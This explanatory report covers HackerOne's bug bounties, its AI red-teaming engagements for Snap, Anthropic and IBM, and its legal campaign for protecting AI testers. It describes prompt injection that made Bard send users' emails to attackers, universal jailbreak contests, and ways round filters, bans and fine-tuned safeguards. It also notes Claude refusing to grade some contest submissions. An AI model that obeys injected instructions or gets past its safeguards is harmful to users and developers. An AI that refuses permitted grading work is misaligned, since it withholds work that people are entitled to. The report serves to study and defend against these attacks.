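# HackerOne's AI red teaming and its campaign for legal protection of AI researchers

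## What is HackerOne, and who leads its work on AI?

HackerOne is a San Francisco company that connects organisations with outside security researchers and runs their bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in an organisation's systems. A press release from HackerOne (2026) names General Motors, Goldman Sachs, the US Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic among its customers. The company's work on AI grew out of bug bounties, its original business. It now applies the same arrangement to AI systems, and it has urged governments to protect people who test those systems in good faith from lawsuits and prosecution.

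### How a bug bounty works

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), an economic study that uses HackerOne's data, treats bug bounties as a form of gig work. Researchers earn money only when they find and explain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

The customer starts by publishing rules that list the assets researchers may attack, such as web domains, source code, phone apps or hardware. HackerOne's *Glossary* calls these assets the scope. A bounty table beside the scope gives the price the customer will pay for each kind of bug. HackerOne warns researchers in its documentation that a customer can permit attacks only on systems it hosts itself, so scope matters legally as well as practically. The code-hosting company GitHub, which runs its bounty on the platform, puts some github.com subdomains off limits in its *Rules of Engagement* because other companies operate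 them.

Researchers then test whatever interests them and file reports through the platform. The reports go through triage, which Salesforce's training material describes as a standard process for judging whether a submission is a reproducible security flaw. HackerOne's analysts usually make the first check. *HackerOne Process*, an internal handbook page at GitLab, another software company, describes what the customer does next. GitLab's staff review HackerOne's validation, question the reporter if necessary, and remove duplicates and out-of-scope reports. They score the severity of the remaining reports on a common industry scale, open tickets for the engineers who will fix the flaws, and handle the awards. HackerOne's triage service is optional, and GitHub has its own team review every submission instead.

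HackerOne also hosts vulnerability disclosure programmes, which some organisations prefer. Such a programme provides a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment.

Checking reports has become the hard part of HackerOne's business. In April 2026 the company said that submissions had grown 76% in a year and that its checks confirmed about a quarter of findings as exploitable. Much of the growth comes from researchers using AI tools. Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the surge began in February 2026 and that third-quarter volume was 130% higher than a year before. The company now verifies researchers' identities before they can submit to a bounty programme. It also uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and these agents process nearly half of all reports. If a researcher comments on an automatic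 closure, a person reviews the report.

Lee says that in October 2026 HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. In the same month, a customer complained in a review on AWS Marketplace's *HackerOne* page that triage ran months past the agreed deadline. Both can be true, since Lee's figure covers only new reports in the most serious category.

### Income and size

In its early years HackerOne made its money from commission, taking 20% of every bounty a customer paid, according to Fortune (2015). Subscriptions now provide a large part of its income. AWS Marketplace lists a year's access to the platform at $500,000, though buyers can ask for a private offer, and customers pay a further charge when rewards to researchers exceed the amount they have committed. Besides bounties, HackerOne sells code audits, AI red teaming and penetration tests, in which a small vetted team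 attacks a system for a fixed period. It has raised $159 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

HackerOne's most advertised figure is the total its customers pay to researchers, which measures activity, not the company's revenue. By mid-2015, customers had paid just over $3 million since the company began. In December 2025, HackerOne (2025) put the annual total at $81 million, up 13%. The newest figure, from the annual research report by HackerOne (2026), is $89.1 million for the twelve months to June 2026, up another 10%. The report draws on 92,194 valid vulnerability reports.

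SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* says that the 100 largest programmes paid $51 million of the $81 million in bounties, while the average active programme paid almost $42,000 in the year. HackerOne claims a community of more than 2 million researchers, but the number of valid reports in the latest year means that at most about one in twenty of them filed one. Chief executive Kara Sprague said in a 2026 McKinsey interview, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, that the company works with close to 20% of the Fortune 500 and almost 40% of the Fortune 50.

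AI still accounts for a small but fast-growing share of bounties. SecurityBrief, reporting on HackerOne's 2025 data, put bounties for AI vulnerabilities at just over $2.1 million, more than four times the previous year's sum but under 3% of the $81 million total. That figure excludes what customers pay HackerOne itself for AI testing. Valid AI reports kept increasing, and by 2026 HackerOne counted a 222% rise over two years. The fastest-growing types included system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its developer's hidden instructions, and misinformation, which rose 455%. A traditional bug bounty would have had no obvious place for misinformation reports, since a chatbot can give false answers without anyone breaking into it.

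### Security, safety and good faith

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its owner can fix the weakness. The term comes from conventional security, where a red team plays the attacker. *AI Security 101*, an explainer by Sherrets on HackerOne's website, applies the term to both the model and the software around it, and includes hostile attacks and misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to a narrower use of the term that covers little more than typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. CSET says this use leaves out AI systems that do not work with language and favours safety over security.

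HackerOne sells tests of both AI security and AI safety. Its guide for customers, *AI Systems Testing*, defines AI security as protecting a system against outsiders who manipulate it, for instance by stealing the model, corrupting its training data or getting past its access controls. It defines AI safety as preventing harmful, biased or unreliable outputs.

HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes one case of each. The security case concerns Bard, Google's former AI assistant, which gained access to users' email and documents in 2023. Within 24 hours of that launch, three researchers showed that instructions planted in material Bard read could make it send a user's emails to an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. Google paid $20,000 for the report. In the safety case, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wanted to know whether its image generator would produce pictures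 in eight harmful categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. A generator that produces such a picture has an AI flaw even if nobody has broken into anything and no data has leaked, because the term broadly covers any weakness or unintended behaviour, whether or not it is a security vulnerability.

The line between safety and security is less clear than it looks from the two cases. HackerOne's guide classifies the disclosure of sensitive information through hallucination, where a model makes things up, as a safety issue. If an attacker extracted the same information with a planted instruction, it would be a security issue. Because the classification depends on the cause, a customer looking at leaked data may not know at first which kind of issue it is.

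Whether a flaw counts as a security or a safety problem can affect a researcher's legal risk. Good-faith research is testing that is meant to find and fix flaws, is designed to avoid harm, and is not done for extortion or theft. An honest tester may still do much the same things to a computer as a thief would, and most anti-hacking laws are older than the idea of hacking for good, as the open project disclose.io points out in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*. Safe harbors address this problem. They are promises or rules that protect conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met. GitHub's bounty rules include one for security research and vulnerability disclosure, but someone who gets an image generator to draw self-harm might reasonably wonder whether wording like that covers their work. HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor of January 2026 addresses that doubt. Johnson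 (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes it as a voluntary framework that also covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour.

### Who does what

Kara Sprague has run HackerOne since 4 November 2024, when she took over from Marten Mickos. She was previously chief product officer at F5, which sells software for delivering and securing applications. She ran a product business there with $1.3 billion in annual revenue, according to HackerOne's September 2024 announcement of her appointment. Before that she worked at the consultancy McKinsey and as an engineer at Oracle and Hewlett-Packard. One of her degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is in technology and public policy.

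Sprague was still chief executive in November 2026, when Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, asked her whether machines that find bugs make a crowd of human researchers obsolete. She answered that AI lowers the value of routine findings but strengthens the crowd, because people bring a variety of approaches that several similar models may not. She has an obvious interest in that answer. She also said that payouts to researchers rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026. If that figure and the annual totals count the same payments, nearly all the growth in the year to June 2026 came after December, at about the time AI-assisted reports began arriving in large numbers. So customers are still paying for findings, and paying more, but the payout figures don't show how much of the credit belongs to the researchers and how much to their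 tools.

As chief product officer, Nidhi Aggarwal decides what HackerOne builds. SecurityInformed (2025) reported her appointment on 12 June 2025, with a brief to unite the company's products around AI agents that help find and fix flaws. She previously co-founded Qwiklabs, a cloud-computing business that Google bought, and helped lead the data company Tamr. She has a doctorate in computer science. HackerOne's *Nidhi Aggarwal* page still listed her in that post in September 2026.

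One of her products, HackerOne's in-house AI assistant Hai, uses Claude models from Anthropic, whose systems HackerOne tests. Anthropic's customer story *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, which quotes Aggarwal, says Hai cut the time to validate a report from 20 minutes to 5. Because each company is the other's customer, neither is a disinterested source on the other.

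Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, was its senior director of product management as of July 2026, according to the company's *Michiel Prins* page. Prins had previously co-founded a penetration-testing company whose clients included Twitter and Facebook. When HackerOne was introducing AI red teaming to the security industry, Prins did much of the explaining, for example on the Security Weekly podcast episode *AI Red Teaming Comes to Bug Bounties* (2025). Prins also writes about AI that does the testing itself. Prins's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* reviews the special rules under which HackerOne admits "hackbots", AI agents that hunt for bugs and report them.

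Dane Sherrets speaks for HackerOne about its AI red-teaming engagements. Sherrets advises large companies and governments on how to use bug bounties and AI red teaming, and previously specialised in mobile app security. An older profile, Dark Reading's *Dane Sherrets* page, lists the title senior solutions architect. By June 2026, when the trade magazine CSO interviewed Sherrets, the title was staff innovation architect; the post can't be confirmed after that date. Sherrets told the magazine that the same attack on an AI system might work once in a hundred tries, or ten times, or ninety. This makes bounty reports harder to verify, because an analyst normally repeats the researcher's steps and expects the same result. An analyst who tries a one-in-a-hundred attack a few times will probably see nothing and could wrongly reject a sound report.

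Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, leads the legal and political side of its work on AI. According to the company's *Ilona Cohen* page, which still gave her that title in late November 2026, she oversees its legal and compliance functions, leads its public policy work around the world, and advises the board and the executive team.

Cohen started out in private practice at the law firm WilmerHale and then served as counsel to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee. She then spent nearly four years in the Obama White House. Stanford Law School's *Ilona Cohen* page lists two posts there: special assistant to the president and associate White House counsel, and then general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget. That office prepares the president's budget and oversees how federal departments carry out policy. There she helped design and carry out the administration's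 technology initiatives. She also belonged to the core White House group that drew up President Obama's long-term cybersecurity strategy. After leaving government, she became chief legal and compliance officer at Aledade, a health-care company, and moved to HackerOne in 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Ilona Cohen* page.

Cohen oversees both legal work and lobbying at HackerOne, and the two overlap on AI research. She has argued for protecting AI testers in letters and testimony to US officials, and the company publishes safe harbor terms for its customers to adopt. Her government experience helps explain why HackerOne's requests go to particular agencies and concern particular statutes. The company also has a commercial reason to make these requests, because its business depends on researchers willing to test other people's systems, and fear of a lawsuit keeps some of them away.

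## How does HackerOne test AI systems, and for which developers?

HackerOne's AI red teaming pays outside researchers for results, as a bug bounty does. But each engagement runs for a fixed period, and researchers look for specific failures the customer chose in advance. Customers include developers that train their own models, chiefly Anthropic and IBM, and companies that build AI into other products, such as Snap and Adobe.

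### One engagement from start to finish

At the start of an engagement, the customer lists the models and systems that researchers may attack and decides which harms matter most. HackerOne's advisers then work out how someone might cause those harms, write a test plan, and look for researchers with suitable skills. HackerOne's 2025 sales brief, *AI Red Teaming*, sets out a timetable of about a week for preparation, 15 or 30 days for testing and a week for the final report. The advisers help judge findings as they come in. Afterwards they match the findings to published lists of AI risks for the customer's lawyers and compliance staff, and check that the fixes work.

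Snap went through these steps before it launched its first text-to-image product. The product used several image models that already had safeguards, but Snap wanted further testing because of who uses its app. It was especially concerned about images harmful to young people. Snap chose a capture-the-flag format, a common security exercise in which players hunt for set targets. Each flag was a written description of an image that would break Snap's rules. According to HackerOne, Snap put a price on every flag and adjusted the prices to keep researchers interested. Once someone captured a flag, Snap removed it so that the other researchers would move on.

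HackerOne picked 21 researchers from around the world, since harmful imagery takes different forms in different cultures. It admitted only vetted adults and asked them beforehand how well they could tolerate offensive material. The platform blurred harmful pictures until a viewer chose to see them. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, was surprised that many of the researchers knew little about AI and still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

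The first round had over 100 flags. For the second, Snap used only ten, which it expected to be much harder, and offered more money for each. Only four of the 21 researchers captured any. The safeguards evidently stopped most of the researchers most of the time, but HackerOne doesn't report how many attempts they made, so the failure rate is unknown. The results also can't show whether the product improved between rounds, because Snap changed both the targets and the rewards. Snap added the researchers' prompts to the benchmark it uses for safety testing.

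### Why AI flaws are hard to verify

Sherrets said Snap's reviewers couldn't rely on recreating a finding because a generative model gives a different answer each time. Sherrets described to CSO an attack that works once in a hundred tries. An analyst would need about 300 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing such an attack work at least once.

Snap's reviewers got around the problem by judging the submitted picture. Because several researchers might send different pictures for the same flag, Snap gave the bounty to the most realistic one and paid bonuses for other useful submissions. This method shows that the generator produced a forbidden picture at least once, but not how often an ordinary user would see one.

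Anthropic's contests look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden question. Anthropic gives every participant the same list of questions and requires detailed answers to all of them, so one lucky answer isn't enough. In a public contest in 2025, Anthropic had Claude grade the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them.

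### What Anthropic has tested through HackerOne

Anthropic's work with HackerOne began with an invite-only programme that paid researchers for finding safety problems in its public models. On 8 August 2024 Anthropic announced that it would extend the programme to safeguards it hadn't yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says researchers could earn up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological weapons or hacking. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That seems too strong, since Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find such flaws.

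The trial in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) offered the same top prize and appears to have grown out of this expansion. Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of these filters and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run for commercial use, which gave it an advantage over a practical product. HackerOne supported this bounty, while two AI testing companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested other versions of the prototype.

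Anthropic then put a more practical version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited the public to break it. The contest this time had eight questions, all related to chemical weapons. It opened without prizes, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and published the terms on HackerOne. Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four entrants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic rewarded all four, paying $55,000 in total.

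HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question to get those numbers. In total, 13,960 users tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats. About 1% of the smaller group finished, or about 0.03% of all users. Even the lower rate matters, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with others. However, the contest was easier than a real attack because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have responded to repeated attacks.

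In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) launched another invite-only programme with HackerOne. It raised the top reward to $25,000 and gave researchers early access to updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Testing ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Its announcement includes the dates and rewards but no results.

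HackerOne's part in two later tests is unclear because Anthropic doesn't name the bounty platform for either. In 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had attacked a new generation of its filters 198,000 times over 1,700 hours, and had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An external bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model released in June 2026, also produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But Anthropic adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. The bounty was only part of the testing of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours on it in total.

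Researchers at Amazon, working outside the bounty, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. When the US government learned of their report, days after the model's release, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A bounty for universal jailbreaks isn't designed to catch a narrow bypass like this one.

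When Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026, it also introduced a HackerOne programme through which security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a five-level scale for their severity. As Anthropic describes the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it

- takes an attacker further beyond existing tools
- works on more kinds of task
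- needs less effort to turn into an attack
- is easier for others to find.

The scale partly addresses the problem of variable outputs, because an analyst can give a jailbreak that needs many retries a lower score for ease of use instead of rejecting it as impossible to reproduce. The score also depends on the date. A jailbreak that let a model find a famous flaw before anyone knew of it would rate as serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has an interest in this approach because it supports the company's view that Amazon's finding was minor.

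Anthropic runs a separate bounty on HackerOne for its infrastructure and code. Under its policy of 7 May 2026, this bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to report by email. Most safety problems with Claude therefore fall outside the bounty.

HackerOne also pays to use Anthropic's Claude, which powers its assistant Hai. HackerOne uses Hai to add detail to reports during AI red teaming, so another developer might reasonably ask whether findings about its systems pass through a competitor's model. According to Anthropic, HackerOne runs Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, within HackerOne's existing cloud environment. Nothing suggests that this arrangement has affected any test result.

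### IBM, Adobe and the competition

IBM's programme covers Granite, a family of language models that anyone can download. IBM offers up to $100,000 in total across all bounties. Researchers invited by HackerOne try to jailbreak Granite while Granite Guardian, a separate safety filter, is running. IBM chose this set-up because it expects businesses to use the models in a similar way, and because it learns little from attacks that the filter already stops. But the programme doesn't test Granite without the filter, and anyone who downloads the models can run them that way.

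IBM uses successful attacks to generate artificial training data for later versions of Granite. Before the programme began, IBM reported that jailbreaks from a standard test set succeeded 0.03% of the time against Granite with the filter on. A bounty could show whether the rate stays that low when people invent new attacks. Neither IBM's announcement nor HackerOne's gives any results, such as the number of jailbreaks or the amount paid.

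A company that builds on other people's models usually has fewer ways to fix the problems a test finds. IBM can retrain Granite, but a company that rents a model may have to add filters, restrict a feature or ask the supplier for a fix. Snap was in roughly this position, with several models behind one product. Adobe belongs to both groups, since it trains its Firefly image and video models and also puts AI assistants into Acrobat and Photoshop. Adobe, which HackerOne names as a customer for its AI work, has added a special tier to its bug bounty that pays up to $15,000 for the most serious vulnerabilities in AI features. In the program's rules, Adobe lists the AI attacks that interest it most and the findings it won't accept.

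OpenAI recruits its own jailbreak testers, who apply to it directly and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a later version of this contest an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, twice what Anthropic offered in May 2025.

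In a 2025 sales brief, HackerOne calls itself "the only crowdsourced security platform working with foundational models" and cites Anthropic and IBM Granite. The claim is false in 2026 if it covers any kind of bounty for a model developer. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI's general safety and security bounties both run on Bugcrowd, a direct competitor. There are also specialists such as 0DIN, whose bug bounty for generative AI accepts jailbreaks. HackerOne could defend a narrower claim, that no other crowdsourced platform was running paid jailbreak contests for a major developer in 2025. Even then, HackerOne wasn't Anthropic's only outside help, because other companies also tested its filters.

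### Do human testers still have an edge?

Sprague argued for human testers by telling Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of bug in large numbers but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, for example when customers can abuse a refund process. She declined to say how long human testers would keep this advantage. To support her case, she cited the 222% rise in valid AI reports and a doubling in the number of programmes covering AI systems, both over two years.

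Those figures show that customers want their AI systems tested, but they don't compare human testing with automated testing. Of the researchers behind the reports whom HackerOne surveyed in 2025, 70% said they use AI themselves.

The growth figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In 2025 HackerOne announced that 1,121 programmes included AI, 270% more than a year before. That implies about 300 programmes in 2024, and doubling 300 gives about 600, far fewer than 1,121. Most likely, the company counted differently. The 2025 total in HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* also includes programmes that had merely received a valid AI report. The company's count of valid AI reports has a similar problem. HackerOne reported a 210% rise in 2025 alone, so a 222% rise over two years would mean growth of only about 4% in the second year, unless the company changed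 its definition.

Sprague also cited a survey in which 68% of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. HackerOne surveyed 408 of its own active researchers, so the results would leave out anyone who had quit because AI made bug hunting unprofitable. The answers are good evidence of how working researchers see their jobs, but HackerOne would need to compare people and AI on the same targets to show whether people or AI find more bugs.

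Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people and AI increasingly work together. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers a bounty for flaws in WordPress, the website software, where the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, September 2026) describes how the small company Hacktron AI used Claude to help it break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. Agents working alone were still rare a year earlier. BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’* says they contributed just over 560 valid findings to HackerOne's 2025 report.

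Anthropic's early work on its filters allows a rough comparison of automated and human testing. The company ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts and found that the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A developer can easily repeat such a test after every change. But only the people in the public contest showed that someone could defeat the whole system with one method. Arbisser expects automation to take over each kind of test as it becomes familiar, but thinks people will still be needed to understand problems in new areas.

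That comparison dates from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. By June 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos 5, that was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, which block hacking, including bug bounty work, until Anthropic has a better way to identify legitimate users. Most HackerOne researchers have therefore had to use weaker models. HackerOne's latest annual figures end in June 2026, so they can't show how much of the human advantage would remain if everyone could use a model like Mythos 5.

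## What legal protection has HackerOne asked governments for?

HackerOne's customers give researchers permission to attack their AI systems. Someone who tests a chatbot uninvited may not have permission, and could face claims under two US federal laws. Since 2023, HackerOne has asked the US government to protect such testers under both laws. By late 2025 it had won neither protection, although the Copyright Office, in refusing one of them, gave reasons that help testers defend themselves.

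### How the two laws could reach an AI tester

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. It covers people who use a computer without permission or go beyond the permission they have, and it allows some victims to sue. Most well-known AI models run on the developer's own computers, under terms of service that often forbid users to bypass the safeguards. A prosecutor or a company could argue that a tester who breaks those terms, or comes back after a ban, has no authorisation.

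Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Software can be a copyrighted work, so a tester might break this law without copying anything. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a lock counts only if a user normally has to supply information or apply some process to get access. A password is the standard example. A chatbot's refusal to answer a question is much less obviously a lock of this kind.

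Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban itself is stopping lawful uses, or probably will in the next three years. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015.

### The 2022 charging policy and its gap

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing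 any CFAA charge, and inform the deputy attorney general before going against its advice.

Cohen, HackerOne's legal chief, objected in the company's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) that the policy covers research done for security purposes and so may leave out much of what HackerOne calls AI safety testing, such as tests for bias, discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

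The gap is probably narrower than the letter suggests. Under the same policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites, a method researchers use to detect discrimination. A tester who only breaks a chatbot's usage rules therefore has some protection, whatever kind of flaw they are looking for. The risk is higher for someone who knowingly enters a closed part of the system, and perhaps for someone the company has banned. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can apply their own computer crime laws.

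### The copyright campaign

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne began its copyright campaign that December by supporting the petition in its *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023), but it wanted the exemption to include discrimination and other harmful outputs. It also asked the Office to confirm that the existing security exemption covered some AI research, such as work on the safety of an AI system's users. That would have protected some of the research without a new exemption.

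HackerOne worked closely with the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for a better legal environment for security research and AI red teaming. Cohen sits on the council's advisory committee. The council drafted an exemption for "good-faith AI trustworthiness research" that would cover computer programs on any device running an AI system, generative or not.

The campaign had support in government. On 15 April 2024 John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May.

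Cohen testified at the Office's hearing on 17 April. According to the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), she said that researchers deliberately bypass a model's safeguards to find the rare cases in which it produces something undesirable, so that its owner can fix them. She also described a problem in HackerOne's own business. When a software company hires HackerOne to test a product, the researchers may find a flaw in the underlying language model, which belongs to someone else. They have the customer's permission but not the model owner's, and Cohen said there was concern about whether to report such flaws. This must be fairly common, since many companies build on other companies' models, but she gave no specific case or numbers.

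The opponents included trade associations for film studios, record companies, news publishers and video game makers, as well as the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They mainly objected that the exemption was too broad. Steven Englund, a lawyer for the entertainment and news groups, said it would apply to "any computer under the sun". He said it would even let people bypass the login systems of Netflix and Spotify, because those services use AI to make recommendations.

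Michael Ayers, speaking for the Blu-ray licensing body, raised the example of a disc player that uses AI to sharpen the picture. He asked whether a researcher would be free to break the player's locks to check whether it treated people of different races differently. Ayers meant this as a warning, but Harley Geiger, the council's coordinator, called it a "terrific example" of research the exemption should protect.

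Morgan Reed, president of ACT, a trade association for app developers, agreed that bias testing was important but thought copyright law was the wrong place to deal with it. Reed added that a company can't tell an unannounced researcher from a malicious hacker, and has good reason to block both. Geiger replied that companies could still block anyone they liked, and that the exemption would only protect researchers from liability under Section 1201 afterwards.

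A Commerce Department official then asked whether a jailbreak prompt would violate Section 1201 without an exemption. David Taylor, representing the DVD licensing body, thought it would not. He compared such prompts to video game cheats, which change how a program behaves without unlocking access to it. Geiger thought a prompt could violate the law if it gave access to protected information. He added that if the Copyright Office disagreed, it would be excellent to have that "in writing".

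This left the supporters in an awkward position, because to get an exemption they had to argue that AI testers might well be breaking the law. If the exemption was refused because the law didn't apply, many testers would be nearly as well off as if it had been granted.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on the recommendation of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. Perlmutter accepted that the research was socially important and thought it would probably count as fair use of any copyrighted code involved.

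Before ruling on the request, she narrowed it to generative AI that a company offers as an online service, the only kind for which there was evidence. The supporters hadn't shown that Section 1201 hindered research on other kinds of AI, or found a problem with models that researchers can download and run themselves, where no company can close their accounts.

She found that the platforms' control of access was holding back research on online services, and that an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't change this. A company can suspend an account, limit requests or alter a model during a study, whatever copyright law permits. A paper by some of the academics who supported the exemption had conceded that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions.

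The supporters' examples had the same weakness. One research team left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main jailbreaking experiments because repeated attempts led to suspensions, but the team didn't say that fear of legal action had influenced the decision. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. The researcher opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Perlmutter found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

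She then considered whether the researchers' techniques would break Section 1201 at all:

- **New accounts after a ban.** A login system is a genuine lock, and hacking into one could break the law. But someone who opens a new account enters a valid username and password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without permission.
- **Getting round rate limits.** These limits cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. They require users to wait, not to supply anything, so they don't work as locks. Testers who slow down their requests are staying within the limit, and OpenAI publishes instructions for doing so. Perlmutter had little evidence about testers who switch internet addresses, but thought that this probably wasn't circumvention either.
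- **Jailbreak prompts.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass a model's filters, so the filters don't control access to the system. As far as Perlmutter could tell, the system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.
- **Fine-tuning.** Extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. Perlmutter doubted that the original safety training counted as a lock, partly because harmless extra training can weaken it by accident.

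She noted that treating new accounts as outside Section 1201 was "not an approval of this conduct". A company can still enforce its contract. She also suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to apply again if they could show that Section 1201 was the obstacle.

### How much of a victory was it?

Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomed the ruling's treatment of common testing methods but called the refusal a setback. It says the decision "clearly states" that methods such as jailbreak prompts and opening a new account after a ban don't violate Section 1201. That describes the result fairly, but with more confidence than Perlmutter did. She repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her, so a court with different evidence could disagree.

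The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, where Geiger works, more cautiously concludes that people who use only these techniques "may not be liable" and would have grounds to resist if a company threatened to sue. It warns that breaking encryption or copy protection to study an AI system for non-security reasons is probably still illegal, so a researcher who did this to examine the AI in Ayers's Blu-ray player could face legal trouble.

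Cohen attributes the refusal to weak evidence and the finding that most of the techniques aren't circumvention. She leaves out the finding about the platforms' control of access, which is the least helpful one for HackerOne's campaign. If Perlmutter was right, even a complete win would have left most AI testers facing the same bans. They would also need promises from the companies, which is the approach HackerOne took in January 2026 with its AI Research Safe Harbor.

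The next round of exemptions is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and in October the Register announced that she intended to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the exemption for good-faith security research, so that protection should last until October 2030. The Office has sorted the contested renewal and the new requests into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. The overview names only a class on software repair, so it does not show whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption or whether HackerOne is involved.

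A new petition would be stronger with evidence that the last one lacked, such as a researcher who gave up a project specifically because of Section 1201. Supporters could at least show that technology companies use the law against people who bypass their controls. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page covers Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results. A judge dismissed the case in 2026 but allowed Google to refile. However, commercial scraping is very different from bias testing, and the dismissal supports the view that such claims are weak.

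### The requests to the Justice Department and the White House

HackerOne wrote to the Justice Department on 16 April 2024, the day before the copyright hearing. The recipients included Lynch, who had just written in support of AI research. Cohen mainly asked the department to extend its charging policy to good-faith AI red teaming for non-security harms. The policy would still not cover extortion or the removal of large volumes of data.

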